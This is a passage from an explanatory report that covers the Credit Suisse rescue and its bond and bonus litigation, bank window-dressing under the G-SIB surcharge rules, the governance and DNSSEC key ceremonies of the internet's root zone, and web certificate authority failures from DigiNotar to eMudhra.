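Credit Suisse, then Switzerland's second-largest bank, was on the FSB's list and had a plan of this kind. After years of scandals and losses at the bank, customers withdrew more than 100 billion Swiss francs in the last three months of 2022. The failure of two American banks in March 2023 made the remaining customers more nervous. On 15 March the Swiss National Bank and FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, announced that Credit Suisse still met its capital and liquidity requirements, according to Moneycab's *Bundesgericht bestätigt Streichung von Boni für frühere CS-Kader*. Four days later the government announced that UBS, the country's largest bank, would take over Credit Suisse.

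The statement of 15 March was accurate about Credit Suisse's capital. The bank had ended 2022 with common equity of about 14% of its risk-weighted assets, well above its required minimum. But capital is the difference between what a bank owns and what it owes, so a bank with enough capital can still run short of cash when customers who doubt it withdraw their money. By the end of March, Credit Suisse had drawn CHF 168 billion in emergency liquidity, which it later repaid.

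FINMA and its foreign counterparts had prepared to write off the shares and convert more than CHF 50 billion of bonds into new shares. The government chose the sale instead because it feared that imposing such losses on bondholders worldwide, days after the American failures, would set off a wider crisis. It also doubted that customers would return to a bank that had just gone through the procedure. UBS paid about CHF 3 billion. Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses* reports that the state also offered a CHF 9 billion guarantee against losses and a liquidity backstop of up to CHF 100 billion, both of which UBS later ended.

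Nobody can know whether the prepared plan would have worked. But a plan for the failure of a global bank has limited value if a government will not use it when one fails, and the Swiss had more time to prepare than most governments would. The plan may have strengthened the authorities' position in negotiations, because they could tell both banks they had an alternative that weekend.

Converting bonds also creates capital without creating cash. Swiss law provided no public liquidity backstop when the run began, so the government had to create one by emergency decree. A report listed in the Financial Stability Board's *Press Releases* in 2026 found that few of the board's members had arranged a credible public backstop in advance.

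### The bonds and the courts

As part of the sale, FINMA cancelled about CHF 16 billion of Credit Suisse's additional tier 1 (AT1) bonds. Banks began issuing AT1 bonds after 2008 to absorb losses in a crisis. Shareholders normally lose everything before any bondholder loses money, so investors were angry that Credit Suisse's shareholders received UBS shares while the AT1 holders got nothing.

The Swiss government and FINMA argue that investors should have read the contracts, which allowed a write-off in certain circumstances. In October 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court ruled that FINMA's write-off order lacked a sufficient legal basis, in a lead case among complaints from about 3,600 investors. The court noted that Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements at the time, as the authorities themselves had said on 15 March, four days before the order.

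FINMA and UBS appealed to the Federal Supreme Court, Switzerland's highest court. Mondaq's *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds* explains that the ruling has no effect while the appeal is pending, so the bonds are still worthless. The court had not decided the case as of October 2026.

Investors have had less success abroad. In July 2026, a US appeals court ruled that Switzerland was immune from their claim of about $370 million because it had acted as a regulator rather than a market participant, according to SRF's *US-Berufungsgericht lehnt AT1-Klage gegen die Schweiz ab*. A group of Japanese investors has brought a separate claim before an international arbitration centre.

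After these disputes, an authority may hesitate to cancel bonds in the next bank failure if investors doubt that the cancellation will survive in court. Investors will also demand higher interest on the bonds if they think the authority can decide where they rank in the order of losses.

In September 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the cancellation or reduction of bonuses for Credit Suisse's top three levels of managers, overturning a lower court's decision. It cited the extent of the state aid and rejected the argument that managers should be paid once UBS had ended the support, saying that paying them would create "perverse incentives". The risk of losing a bonus gives managers a more direct reason to avoid a bailout than a surcharge that shareholders pay for.

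### A less dangerous failure, and a larger bank

Defenders of the capital rules can point out that 2008 was much worse. Credit Suisse's depositors lost nothing, its ordinary bondholders kept their claims, the state got its money back, and no other bank on the list failed that spring. Credit Suisse had enough capital for a competitor, UBS, to buy it in a weekend, and cancelling its AT1 bonds, which existed because of the reforms, gave UBS a larger cushion against losses.

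This defence is mostly convincing. A bank with Lehman's thin equity would have been much harder to sell. But the sale required the state to put more than CHF 100 billion at risk, which the reforms were supposed to make unnecessary. It also required a domestic rival big and healthy enough to buy the failing bank.

Switzerland no longer has a rival bank large enough to take over UBS, as UBS took over Credit Suisse. UBS had $1.62 trillion of assets in S&P's 2026 ranking, far more than the country produces in a year. Before the merger, each bank had a 1% capital surcharge, and the combined bank's is 1.5%. The surcharge is meant to discourage excessive size, but the rescue replaced two dangerous banks with a larger one whose failure would be harder to handle.

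The government has since tried to raise UBS's capital requirements, and UBS is resisting. The dispute has led to a debate about whether the bank could or should leave Switzerland. A threat to leave gives a bank strong leverage over a national supervisor, and common standards reduce that leverage only if the bank's new home country would impose equally strict rules.

### Year-end window-dressing

A bank's score depends mainly on its accounts on one known date, usually 31 December. This gives the bank a reason to shrink just before that date and grow again afterwards, a practice known as window-dressing. The IAEA tries to prevent a similar trick at some nuclear plants by sending inspectors at random times.

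A bank just above a threshold can lower its capital requirement by billions of dollars with a small cut to its score. Suppose a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets has a score of 335. Cutting the score by six points would take it below the threshold of 330 and reduce its surcharge by half a percentage point, or $5 billion of equity. Each complexity indicator makes up one-fifteenth of the score, so to achieve this with one indicator, the bank must cut that indicator by 6 × 15 = 90 basis points, or 0.9% of the sample's total. Based on the end-2024 totals in the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, it could do this by reducing the face value of its derivatives by about €6.4 trillion or by selling about €6.8 billion of hard-to-value assets.

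The derivatives figure overstates banks' exposure to losses because banks hold many contracts that offset one another. A bank can lower its score by cancelling an offsetting pair, which hardly changes its exposure.

Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, found evidence that the surcharge rules cause this behaviour. They compared changes over time among banks with different incentives, which helps separate the effect of the rules from ordinary year-end habits. *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* describes quarterly data on 70 large banks in 16 jurisdictions from 2010 to 2022, including several years before the surcharges began in 2016. The research concentrates on derivatives and repos (short-term loans secured by bonds) because banks can quickly cut both.

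Kamil Pliszka and Carina Schlam, two economists at Germany's central bank, found similar evidence. Listed banks cut the relevant exposures at year-end by about twice as much as other banks and reversed the cuts early the next year, according to the abstract reproduced in himaginary (2025), *G-SIBsはウィンドウ・ドレッシング行動を取っているか?*. The pattern was strongest at banks near a threshold or with high surcharges, as expected given the incentive. An earlier study of European Union banks found that a few seemed to have avoided the list in some years, Investment Executive reported.

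The industry disputes the evidence. The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, examined US data from 2018 to 2023 and found no clear case of systematic window-dressing. Three international trade bodies, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, told the Basel Committee that its proposed remedy lacked robust evidence. All four organizations represent banks that would pay more under a stricter rule, and a finding about American banks does not refute findings about European ones. The studies that compare listed banks with other banks are more persuasive, because a seasonal drop in business should affect both.

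The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2024) called window-dressing "unacceptable" and proposed replacing year-end values with averages over the year. The committee was considering averages of daily, month-end or quarter-end figures. Daily figures would be the hardest to manipulate but the most expensive to collect. The committee also warned that window-dressing by some banks raises the scores of banks that don't do it, because scores are shares of a total. The 2026 list still used the method agreed in 2018 and relied mainly on data from the end of 2025.

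### Whether the surcharges reduced risk

Large banks have much more equity than they did in 2008, which makes them safer in at least that respect. In its own 2021 review of the reforms, the FSB found large increases in capital and some decline in the benefit that big banks get from lenders who expect a government rescue. But other rules raised capital at all banks in the same years, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the surcharges.

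The evidence is also mixed on whether surcharges lead banks to shrink. Deutsche Bank was in the 2.5% bucket in 2012 and is now in the 1% bucket, but it also suffered heavy losses and closed businesses for other reasons. JPMorgan has stayed near the top throughout. The total number of listed banks has barely changed, but this is limited evidence because a bank's score depends on its share of the sample.

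The size of a surcharge also depends on how a bank calculates its risk-weighted assets. Many large banks use their own models, which can produce a much lower total than the standard formula. The final part of Basel III, the rules the committee drew up after the crisis, requires a bank's risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of the standard figure. If the formula gives $1 trillion and the bank's model gives $600 billion, the bank must use $725 billion, and a 2% surcharge rises from $12 billion to $14.5 billion.

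The committee agreed on this limit in 2017, but countries have adopted it unevenly. The European Union began to apply most of the package in January 2025, with a long transition for the limit on models, and postponed its new rules on trading risk to 2027. Britain chose to start in January 2027. In the United States, regulators proposed in 2023 to raise capital requirements for the largest banks by about 19%, but dropped the proposal after the industry strongly opposed it. The Federal Reserve has since proposed adjusting its surcharge formula for economic growth and inflation, so that economic growth alone would not raise a bank's surcharge.

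In June 2026, S&P Global Ratings' *Global Banking Insights* described the United States as leading an easing of bank regulation. European and British officials had already delayed parts of their own rules, citing uncertainty about American plans, because they did not want their banks to face tougher requirements than American competitors. The delays broke no treaty, and no international body could order any country to go first.

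## The internet's root: from one government's approval to shared control

The internet's root zone is the master list of top-level domains, such as .com, .org and .fr, and of the servers that answer for each of them. It has roughly 1,400 entries and fits in a file of about two megabytes. Until October 2016, the US government had to approve every change to it. A private non-profit organisation in California now decides on changes, and several outside groups can overrule its board.

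### Where a lookup begins

To reach www.example.org, a computer needs the site's numerical address. It queries a resolver, a server that looks up names for users and usually belongs to their internet provider. A resolver that has just started up queries a root server to find the .org servers. It then queries a .org server to find example.org's own server, which provides the address. The resolver stores the root server's answer for up to two days, so it seldom has to query the root again.

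Whoever controls the root zone therefore decides who runs each top-level domain. They could delete .ru, or give .fr to an outsider who could then redirect web traffic and email meant for .fr addresses. The damage would spread over a day or two as resolvers' cached records expired. But the root zone has authority only because nearly every network uses it. Any network can use a different one, though the same name may then lead to different places on different networks.

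### Postel's email

In the 1990s one man, Jon Postel, held much of this power. He was a computer scientist at the University of Southern California who managed internet names and numbers under US government contracts. The company Network Solutions kept the master copy of the root zone, and the other root servers copied it. On 28 January 1998 Postel emailed eight of the twelve root server operators and asked them to copy the root zone from his server instead. All eight did, and users noticed nothing because the two copies were identical.

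Postel called the change a test. Ira Magaziner, President Clinton's internet adviser, had him reverse it within about a week. The episode showed that the government's authority over the root depended on the operators' cooperation. The operators had complied with Postel because they knew and trusted him, so anyone who deceived or pressured him could have redirected the same servers.

The government then tightened its control. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit, took over Postel's work, and the US Commerce Department required Network Solutions to get the department's approval for each change to the root zone. Verisign, an American company, bought Network Solutions in 2000 and still maintains the root zone file.

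### The change process before and after 2016

For most of the next eighteen years, a change went through five steps:

1. The manager of a top-level domain asked ICANN to change its entry, for example because it had replaced a server.
2. ICANN staff checked that the request came from the right people and that the new servers worked.
3. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, confirmed that ICANN had followed its procedure and authorised the change.
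4. Verisign edited the file and distributed it.
5. The root server operators published it.

American officials described the third step as clerical, and NTIA is not known to have removed any country's domain for political reasons. Still, other governments resented needing American consent to change their own entries. The United States could apply pressure before a request reached that step. In August 2005, a Commerce Department official asked ICANN to delay approving .xxx, a domain for pornography, after thousands of Americans had complained. ICANN rejected the domain in 2007 and approved it in 2011. Other governments had also objected, so the effect of the American request is unclear.

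In March 2014, the year after Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance, NTIA announced that it would give up its role. It ruled out handing it to other governments or an intergovernmental body. Opponents in Congress, led by Senator Ted Cruz, argued that the plan would give Russia and China power over online speech. Four states sued unsuccessfully to stop the plan, and the government's contract with ICANN expired at the end of September 2016.

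The transition removed the third step and left the others largely unchanged. An ICANN affiliate, operating under the older name Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), now checks changes and sends approved ones directly to Verisign. A routine change now requires two organisations to cooperate instead of three, so joint control of each entry became weaker, measured by the number of consents. The new safeguards apply to ICANN as an organisation.

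### Who can overrule ICANN

ICANN's bylaws give these powers to an "Empowered Community" of five groups. They represent the regional registries that hand out internet addresses, the managers of country domains, the businesses and other organisations concerned with domains like .com, ordinary users, and governments. If four groups agree and no more than one objects, they can reject ICANN's budget or dismiss its whole board. Three can block an ordinary change to the bylaws, again if no more than one objects, and ICANN needs the consent of three to change the most important bylaws. The community can also take ICANN to independent arbitration, and a formal review can recommend moving IANA's work to another operator.

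Governments thus make up one of the community's five groups, and no single government has a veto. But none of the groups approves individual changes to the root zone. If ICANN wrongly deleted a country's domain, dismissing the board would take weeks, while resolvers would stop finding the domain within two days. The community never dismissed a board in its first nine years. That may be because the threat of dismissal keeps directors careful, or because groups with different interests would find it hard to agree.

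The root servers are more independent of ICANN. Twelve organisations run them, from well over a thousand sites around the world. ICANN is one of the twelve and cannot give orders to the other eleven. In October 2002 attackers flooded all the root servers with traffic for about an hour. Few users noticed, because resolvers that got no answer from one server tried another. The operators could also refuse to publish a list they thought illegitimate, as Postel's test had shown.

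Nine of the twelve operators are American, however, including NASA, the Defense Department and an army laboratory. The others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. The US government gave up its routine approval, but ICANN and Verisign are American corporations and must still obey American courts and sanctions law, as any American company must. In 2014, people who had won court judgments against Iran, Syria and North Korea over terrorism asked a court to seize those countries' domains from ICANN. An appeals court refused in August 2016 because a seizure would harm too many other people who relied on the system. It did not settle whether a country's domain is property that a creditor could take. Congress could also still pass a law that both corporations would have to follow.

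### Two keys for one file

The original domain name system gave resolvers no way to recognise a forged answer. An attacker could use one to send people to a fake bank website or redirect their email, as Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains. DNSSEC, added later, attaches digital signatures to answers. A resolver checks example.org's signature with a key that .org authenticates, and checks .org's signature with a key that the root authenticates. Nothing above the root can authenticate its public key, so each resolver must already hold a copy.

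The root has two kinds of key. Verisign uses an operational key to sign the root zone. ICANN holds the root key, formally the key signing key, and uses it only to sign a short list of valid keys, including Verisign's. When the system started in 2010, ICANN managed the root key "on behalf of" the US Commerce Department, according to DNSSEC Deployment's *Root zone KSK practice statement issued* (2010).

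The government had considered a more ambitious design that would have shared control among institutions. A diagram it published in 2008, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, would have divided the root key among two or more organisations, and all of them, or some set number, would have had to combine their fragments to sign. The design the government chose also has a threshold rule, but it applies to volunteers who help a single organisation use its key.

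### The key ceremony

ICANN keeps the root key at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. Each site stores it in security modules, tamper-resistant devices that never connect to a network and can destroy the key if someone tries to open them. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* describes the usual schedule of four ceremonies a year, which alternate between the sites.

Each site has seven "crypto officers", volunteers from the technical community. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires them to come from separate organisations and bars anyone affiliated with ICANN or Verisign. Another seven volunteers hold recovery shares. The 21 people listed in IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* come from 17 countries, including Zimbabwe, Chile, Sri Lanka, Brazil and China, and three are American. The volunteers work outside ICANN, but their selection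 is not independent of it because IANA runs the process.

A normal ceremony runs like this:

1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign sends IANA a file with the public keys it wants signed for the next quarter, as CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains.
2. On the day, IANA staff, at least three crypto officers, a Verisign representative and outside auditors enter the secure room. Cameras record everything.
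3. Two staff members open two safes. One holds the security modules and the other holds the officers' smart cards in deposit boxes.
4. Each officer unlocks a box together with the ceremony's administrator. According to Stackscale's *Root DNSSEC KSK ceremony*, the box needs a key from each of them.
5. The cards go into the module one at a time. It starts working after the third.
6. Those present compare a short digital fingerprint of Verisign's file with the one on the screen. If they match, the module signs the keys.
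7. Staff shut the module down, seal the cards in tamper-evident bags and return everything to the safes. IANA publishes the recording.

Every card has the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes in the policy, so the protection comes from the locked boxes and the witnesses in the room. A ceremony can go ahead with any three of a site's seven officers.

The recovery volunteers each hold one of seven shares, which are needed only if all the modules fail. IANA keeps encrypted backups of the root key at both sites, and any five shares can rebuild the key that decrypts those backups. Once a year, each volunteer must prove that they still have their share.

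### What three cards can and cannot prevent

The ceremony makes it very hard for anyone to use the root key secretly. A thief who stole a module would also need three cards, and three corrupt officers could do nothing without the staff who control the building and the safes. In *Signing the root in public* (APNIC, 2025), one of the officers explains that outside witnesses attend to maintain public trust. Outside auditors also check the process, and IANA (2026) reported that the root key had passed its sixteenth audit in a row without exceptions.

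ICANN's own staff are harder to guard against, because the officers' keys open boxes inside ICANN's buildings, and someone with enough time can drill a box open. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) allows staff to do this if too few officers can attend before the current signatures expire. Staff should first try to postpone, or ask the officers to send their box keys by courier. If neither works, they may drill the boxes, provided they film it. The procedure covers officers who are "unavailable", with no exception for those who stay away in protest. The volunteer officers can therefore delay ICANN and expose what it does, but they can't stop it indefinitely.

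This emergency power is needed because signatures from the root key may be valid for at most 21 days. The limit reduces the harm from a wrong signature, but if the supply ran out, every resolver that checks signatures would start rejecting answers. In February 2020, a broken lock on a safe in El Segundo delayed a signing ceremony by several days while a locksmith drilled it. Two months later, the pandemic kept the officers at home, so staff used box keys that officers had mailed to them and produced enough signatures for nine months. If the rules had allowed no exceptions, the system might have failed that year.

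The biggest gap is at Verisign. According to a slide presentation by Ondřej Filip, a Czech crypto officer, ICANN manages the root key and Verisign manages the operational one. The threshold rule covers only the root key. Verisign can sign a new version of the root zone without any volunteer's card, so it technically could sign a false entry that IANA had never approved, and resolvers would accept it.

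Publishing a false entry in the root zone would be risky for Verisign. The zone is public, and anyone can compare today's version with yesterday's, so the change would soon be noticed. A forged answer sent to one victim would be harder to spot. The system therefore relies on outsiders to check the zone's contents and uses joint control only for the key-signing key.

Signatures also prove only who signed a file. If IANA approves a mistaken change, or a court orders a deletion, Verisign will sign the changed file and it will pass every check. Signatures don't help the many users whose resolvers don't check them, or the owners of the many unsigned domains, which include most under .com.

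### A new root key in October 2026

Replacing the root key also requires the consent of resolver operators around the world, which is separate from the ceremony. A new key works only if they trust it. ICANN can publish the key but can't install it on their machines.

Most resolvers automatically accept a new root key if the old one has signed it and it has stayed in the published list for at least 30 days. As Hackaday points out, an attacker who got hold of the root key would therefore have to keep control of the system for more than a month to replace it with their own. The false key would be visible to everyone during that time.

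The first key replacement was due in 2017, but ICANN postponed it for a year because too many resolvers seemed unready. It went ahead on 11 October 2018 with few problems. ICANN expects to use a key for about five years, but the one introduced then lasted eight. In a July 2026 blog post, ICANN cited two reasons for the delay: the pandemic and a move to new security modules, which required a new key.

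According to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, the new key appeared in the root zone on 11 January 2025, resolvers could begin to trust it on 10 February, and it was scheduled to take over on 11 October 2026. By July 2026, more than 95% of the resolvers that send reports had adopted it. An unknown number of resolvers do not send reports, and these may well be the older and more neglected ones.

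The change happened on schedule. The Japanese domain registry JPRS relayed ICANN's statement of 15 October in *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), which said that the switch was complete and that ICANN was looking into reported trouble on some systems. *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, from the German newsletter Domain Brief, found a few local failures but no major ones. One administrator reported that mail servers on older versions of the Ubuntu operating system could no longer look up signed domains, so email piled up. The owner of an Asus router found that its software included only the old key.

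ICANN is due to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. It then plans to change the signature method, introducing a new type of key in 2027 and retiring the present type in 2029. Before the switch, Wessels and Arends called the process smooth and predictable in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*. They work for Verisign and ICANN, but the outcome supports them. However, the new key took almost two years to go from publication to use, which would be far too slow if someone had stolen the old one. ICANN would then have to ask operators to install a replacement by hand.

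### Ukraine's request to cut off Russian domains

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov (2022), wrote to ICANN asking for "strict sanctions" against Russia in the domain name system. Ukraine wanted ICANN to revoke .ru, .рф and .su, permanently or temporarily, as Digital Watch's *Ukraine asks ICANN to cut Russia off from the domain space* reports. It also asked for help revoking those domains' web certificates and for root servers in Russia to be shut down. In a parallel request, Ukraine asked RIPE NCC, the registry that assigns internet addresses in Europe, to withdraw Russian address blocks.

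ICANN refused two days later. Göran Marby (2022), its chief executive, replied that it was an independent technical organisation. He gave several reasons:

- ICANN has no authority to impose sanctions, and its mission does not include punishment.
- Globally agreed policies do not let it disconnect a country's domain on its own initiative. It acts on requests from the people authorised to run that domain, so one country cannot decide what happens to another's.
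- It does not issue web certificates, and independent organisations run most of the root servers.
- Taking sides would do lasting damage to trust in the system.

Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine's Big Ask* suggests that Ukraine had misunderstood ICANN's powers. That is true for certificates and root servers, but less so for domains. IANA could have instructed Verisign to delete .ru, and nothing in the software would have stopped it. Policy and fear of the consequences held ICANN back, which is weaker protection than a technical safeguard but worked in this case.

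The refusal also made practical sense. Cutting off .ru would have disrupted Russian opposition websites and ordinary email as well as government propaganda. Russia had passed a law in 2019 to build its own national domain name system, so many sites would probably have kept working inside the country but become unreachable from outside. Other governments would have learned that their domains depended on staying in favour, and some would have prepared their own roots. RIPE NCC took a similar view of the address blocks. In *ICANN Response*, John Curran (2022) pointed colleagues to the RIPE NCC board's existing position on such disputes.

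Some people in the field thought neutrality still allowed some action. In March 2022, the trade journalist Kevin Murphy (2022) reported in *Latest news of the domain name industry*, 36 internet policy veterans, including current and former ICANN directors, signed an open letter proposing a shared list of sanctioned domains and addresses. Networks could then block those sites, much as they already block sources of spam. This was better than deleting .ru, because it could block a military website without blocking a hospital's. Each network would decide for itself whether to use the list, and a mistake would be easy to undo.

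One refusal is limited evidence about the 2016 reforms. ICANN might also have refused under the old system, and NTIA might have agreed. But the US government, which was already imposing sanctions on Russia, would then have been an obvious second place for Ukraine to ask. An American refusal would have looked like a choice to spare Russia, and an approval would have confirmed what Russia and China had long said about American control.

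### Governments that want control for themselves

Russia and China have argued for years that states should manage the internet's core resources on equal terms, preferably through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. At a treaty conference in Dubai in 2012, Russia proposed giving every state equal rights over internet names and addresses, but withdrew the proposal when Western governments objected. The two countries again called for a larger UN role in a joint statement on 4 February 2022. Support has been less steady elsewhere. India proposed a UN committee of 50 states in 2011, but by 2015 it supported the mixed model, in which companies and civil groups take part alongside governments.

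Their complaint about American jurisdiction is fair, because the main organisations and both key sites are in the United States, whatever the volunteers' nationalities. A third key site could be opened abroad, or a non-American organisation could have a share of the signing, without giving a UN agency any control.

An intergovernmental body would bring its own problems. On 2 March 2022, the day ICANN refused to cut off .ru, the UN General Assembly condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine by 141 votes to 5. Many of those 141 states would have opposed cutting off .ru, but a body that decided by majority could have put it to a vote. If the great powers had vetoes, Russia could have protected .ru, but any of them could also have blocked changes that other countries needed. Under the present rules, a country doesn't need its rivals' approval to replace a server in its own entry.

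The UN reviewed these arrangements in December 2025, twenty years after its World Summit on the Information Society. The General Assembly adopted by consensus an outcome that reaffirmed the mixed model and gave permanent status to the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN discussion meeting that cannot make decisions. Governments that wanted a larger role kept the summit's language about states taking part on an equal footing, but the review gave no UN body authority over the root zone.

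## Web certificates: many authorities, each able to fail alone

The domain name system has one root, but dozens of separate organisations can issue the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. This is separate possession, because each organisation can issue certificates without the others. A mistake or break-in at one can endanger the users of almost any site, including sites that have never dealt with that organisation.

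### What a certificate does

Encryption alone does not stop a browser from connecting to an impostor. To prevent this, a website sends the browser a certificate, a small file that links the site's domain name to a public key. An organisation called a certificate authority signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the domain. Only someone with the matching private key can complete the connection.

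Every browser relies on a list of authorities and their "root" certificates. An authority normally signs intermediate certificates with its root key, then signs websites' certificates with the intermediate keys. The browser follows these signatures up from the website's certificate, and if they lead to a root on its list, it loads the page without a warning.

The browser usually has no record of which authority a site has chosen, so it accepts a signature from any authority it trusts. ITLDC's *When a Certificate Authority Loses Public Trust* explains that a public authority can issue a certificate for almost any domain unless a technical restriction applies. A bank that buys its certificate from a careful authority is therefore still exposed if a careless one issues a certificate for the bank's domain to someone else.

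As with other kinds of separate possession, each extra holder adds risk. If 50 authorities each had an independent 1% chance per year of issuing a false certificate that an attacker can use, the chance that at least one did so would be about 40% a year, compared with about 22% for 25 authorities. But having many authorities also lets a site switch to another if its own fails or raises its prices.

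According to *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model* (Zeltser, 2026), the web's designers in the 1990s assumed that authorities would not issue certificates fraudulently and that browsers would reject revoked ones. There was no public record of issued certificates, so a domain owner could not find out that a false one existed.

### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch authority that sold certificates for websites and government services. An intruder entered its network on 17 June 2011 and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the official investigation by the security company Fox-IT, found that the intruder had taken over all eight servers that managed DigiNotar's authorities. The report identified 531 false certificates, but there may have been more, because DigiNotar kept its logs on the same servers and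 the intruder had tampered with them.

DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a security module that needed a smartcard to activate them. However, the servers had been signing routine lists automatically, which meant that some keys were already active and the intruder could potentially use them without a card. (The module for the internet's root key stays off between ceremonies.)

Staff discovered the false certificates on 19 July, after repairing a routine test that compared issued certificates with the company's records. They revoked the ones they found, hired a security firm, and by the end of the month believed they had contained the problem. They did not warn the public, and they had missed a certificate that worked for every subdomain of google.com.

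On 4 August someone began using that certificate on a large scale to impersonate Google. Hoogstraaten and colleagues could estimate the number of victims because many browsers check with the issuing authority whether a certificate is still valid. DigiNotar's server replied "good" 654,313 times, to 298,140 internet addresses, about 95% of them in Iran, though the number of addresses is only a rough guide to the number of people. The server followed the standard of the time, which allowed it to reply "good" for any certificate not on the revoked list, even if the authority had no record of issuing it. Whoever ran the attack could probably read victims' Gmail and use it to reset their passwords on other services.

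The attack became public on 28 August, when a Gmail user in Iran posted on a Google help forum that Chrome had blocked the site. Chrome ran an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites, and the DigiNotar certificate failed it. Browsers without this check gave no warning. The number of affected addresses was still growing when DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, removed DigiNotar from its list that week. According to Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011), one reason was that DigiNotar had known about false certificates for six weeks without telling Mozilla, even though some were for Mozilla's own add-ons site. Another was that nobody knew how far the breach went.

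The Dutch government believed its own DigiNotar certificates were safe and asked for an exemption for them. Browser makers therefore blocked only DigiNotar's other certificates at first, according to Securelist, a research site run by the security company Kaspersky. Then Fox-IT found that the intruder had also breached the server for government certificates. The government publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, and most browser makers that had not already done so followed. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

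Removing DigiNotar from the list of trusted authorities did not fully block it. Mozilla (2011) explained in a security advisory that browsers could still have accepted DigiNotar's certificates if another authority had signed them too. Mozilla therefore added an explicit block. Signatures from other authorities let a new authority start quickly, but they can also keep a discredited one working.

### How Certificate Transparency works

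After DigiNotar, engineers at Google proposed a system of public records called Certificate Transparency. For an ordinary website certificate, it works like this:

1. The authority sends a preliminary version of the certificate to several public logs, which different organisations run.
2. Each log returns a signed and dated receipt, which is a promise to add the certificate to its public list, usually within a day.
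3. The authority puts the receipts in the final certificate and gives it to the website.
4. A visitor's browser checks for valid receipts from at least two logs with different operators. If they are missing, it rejects the certificate.
5. Domain owners, or monitoring services they use, search the logs for their names. If they find a certificate that they did not request, they ask the authority to revoke it and alert the browser makers.

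The logs are append-only, so operators can add entries but cannot secretly change or delete old ones. The log software computes a short digital fingerprint of each certificate, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this until one fingerprint covers the whole log, which the operator then signs. Changing any old entry would change this final fingerprint, so anyone who had saved an earlier signed fingerprint could detect the alteration. Proving that a certificate is in a log of a billion entries takes only about 30 fingerprints, because 2³⁰ is roughly a billion.

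Certificate Transparency requires receipts from two logs for each certificate, but the log operators do not share control over what an authority issues. They accept certificates from recognised authorities without checking whether the applicant owns the domain. The number of authorities also stayed the same. In the example with 50 authorities, the chance of a false certificate is still about 40% a year, but an attacker who wants it to work in a modern browser has to publish it first.

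Public records do not stop an attack in its first hours, and they help only if someone reads them. Two dishonest log operators could issue receipts for a certificate and then leave it out of their lists. This would be a serious failure, but it would require more parties to fail than DigiNotar's did.

Browser makers adopted the requirement slowly. Chrome has demanded receipts for all new certificates since 2018, but Firefox started only in 2025.

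### What the logs have revealed

In September 2015 Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had not requested. Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued it during internal testing. Google required Symantec to log all its new certificates. In January 2017 an independent researcher used the logs to find more certificates that Symantec and its partners had wrongly issued. Chrome then stopped trusting Symantec's certificates in stages, ending in October 2018, and Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert. Symantec's customers included many major websites, but they had more than a year to replace their certificates.

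Chrome and Mozilla decided in 2024 to stop trusting certificates issued after November of that year by Entrust, another large authority, because it had repeatedly failed to follow the rules. Dickson (2024), in *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, defended Chrome's decision as "reasonable given the potential for harm" and left open the possibility that Entrust could return. The Entrust case is weaker evidence for the logs than the Symantec case, because much of the complaint concerned how Entrust handled problems after they were known.

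The logs also make it easier to remove an authority without breaking existing websites. When Chrome dropped Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary in 2025, it rejected only certificates whose earliest log receipt was dated after 31 July, according to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025). An authority can write a false date on a certificate, as the Chinese company WoSign did to avoid an earlier deadline, but it cannot backdate a receipt from an honestly run log.

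A case in September 2025 showed how long a false certificate can sit in the logs before anyone acts. Fina, a Croatian authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the numerical address of a public domain name resolver run by the American company Cloudflare. Fina said it made them for internal testing. The first dated from February 2024, but they became widely known only after posts on public forums more than 18 months later. Zhang (2025) noted in *Incident Report* that three were still valid, and Fina revoked these within a day of that report.

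Cloudflare runs its own log and alerts its customers to suspicious certificates, yet it missed these. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains that its alerts did not cover certificates for numerical addresses. Cloudflare also received too many alerts to review by hand, so it had not turned them on for all its own domains. Staff then misjudged the first two reports from outsiders. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates in an attack. Chrome, Firefox and Apple's software did not trust Fina by default, but Microsoft's did.

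### The eMudhra keys of October 2026

On 17 October 2026 a researcher known as Wayne reported that anyone could work out the private keys of eight intermediate certificates belonging to eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority. The company had generated the keys in April 2025 with almost no randomness. One was the number 4 (Helme, 2026, *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*). EMudhra traced the fault to a key ceremony, a formal procedure meant to ensure that keys are generated safely.

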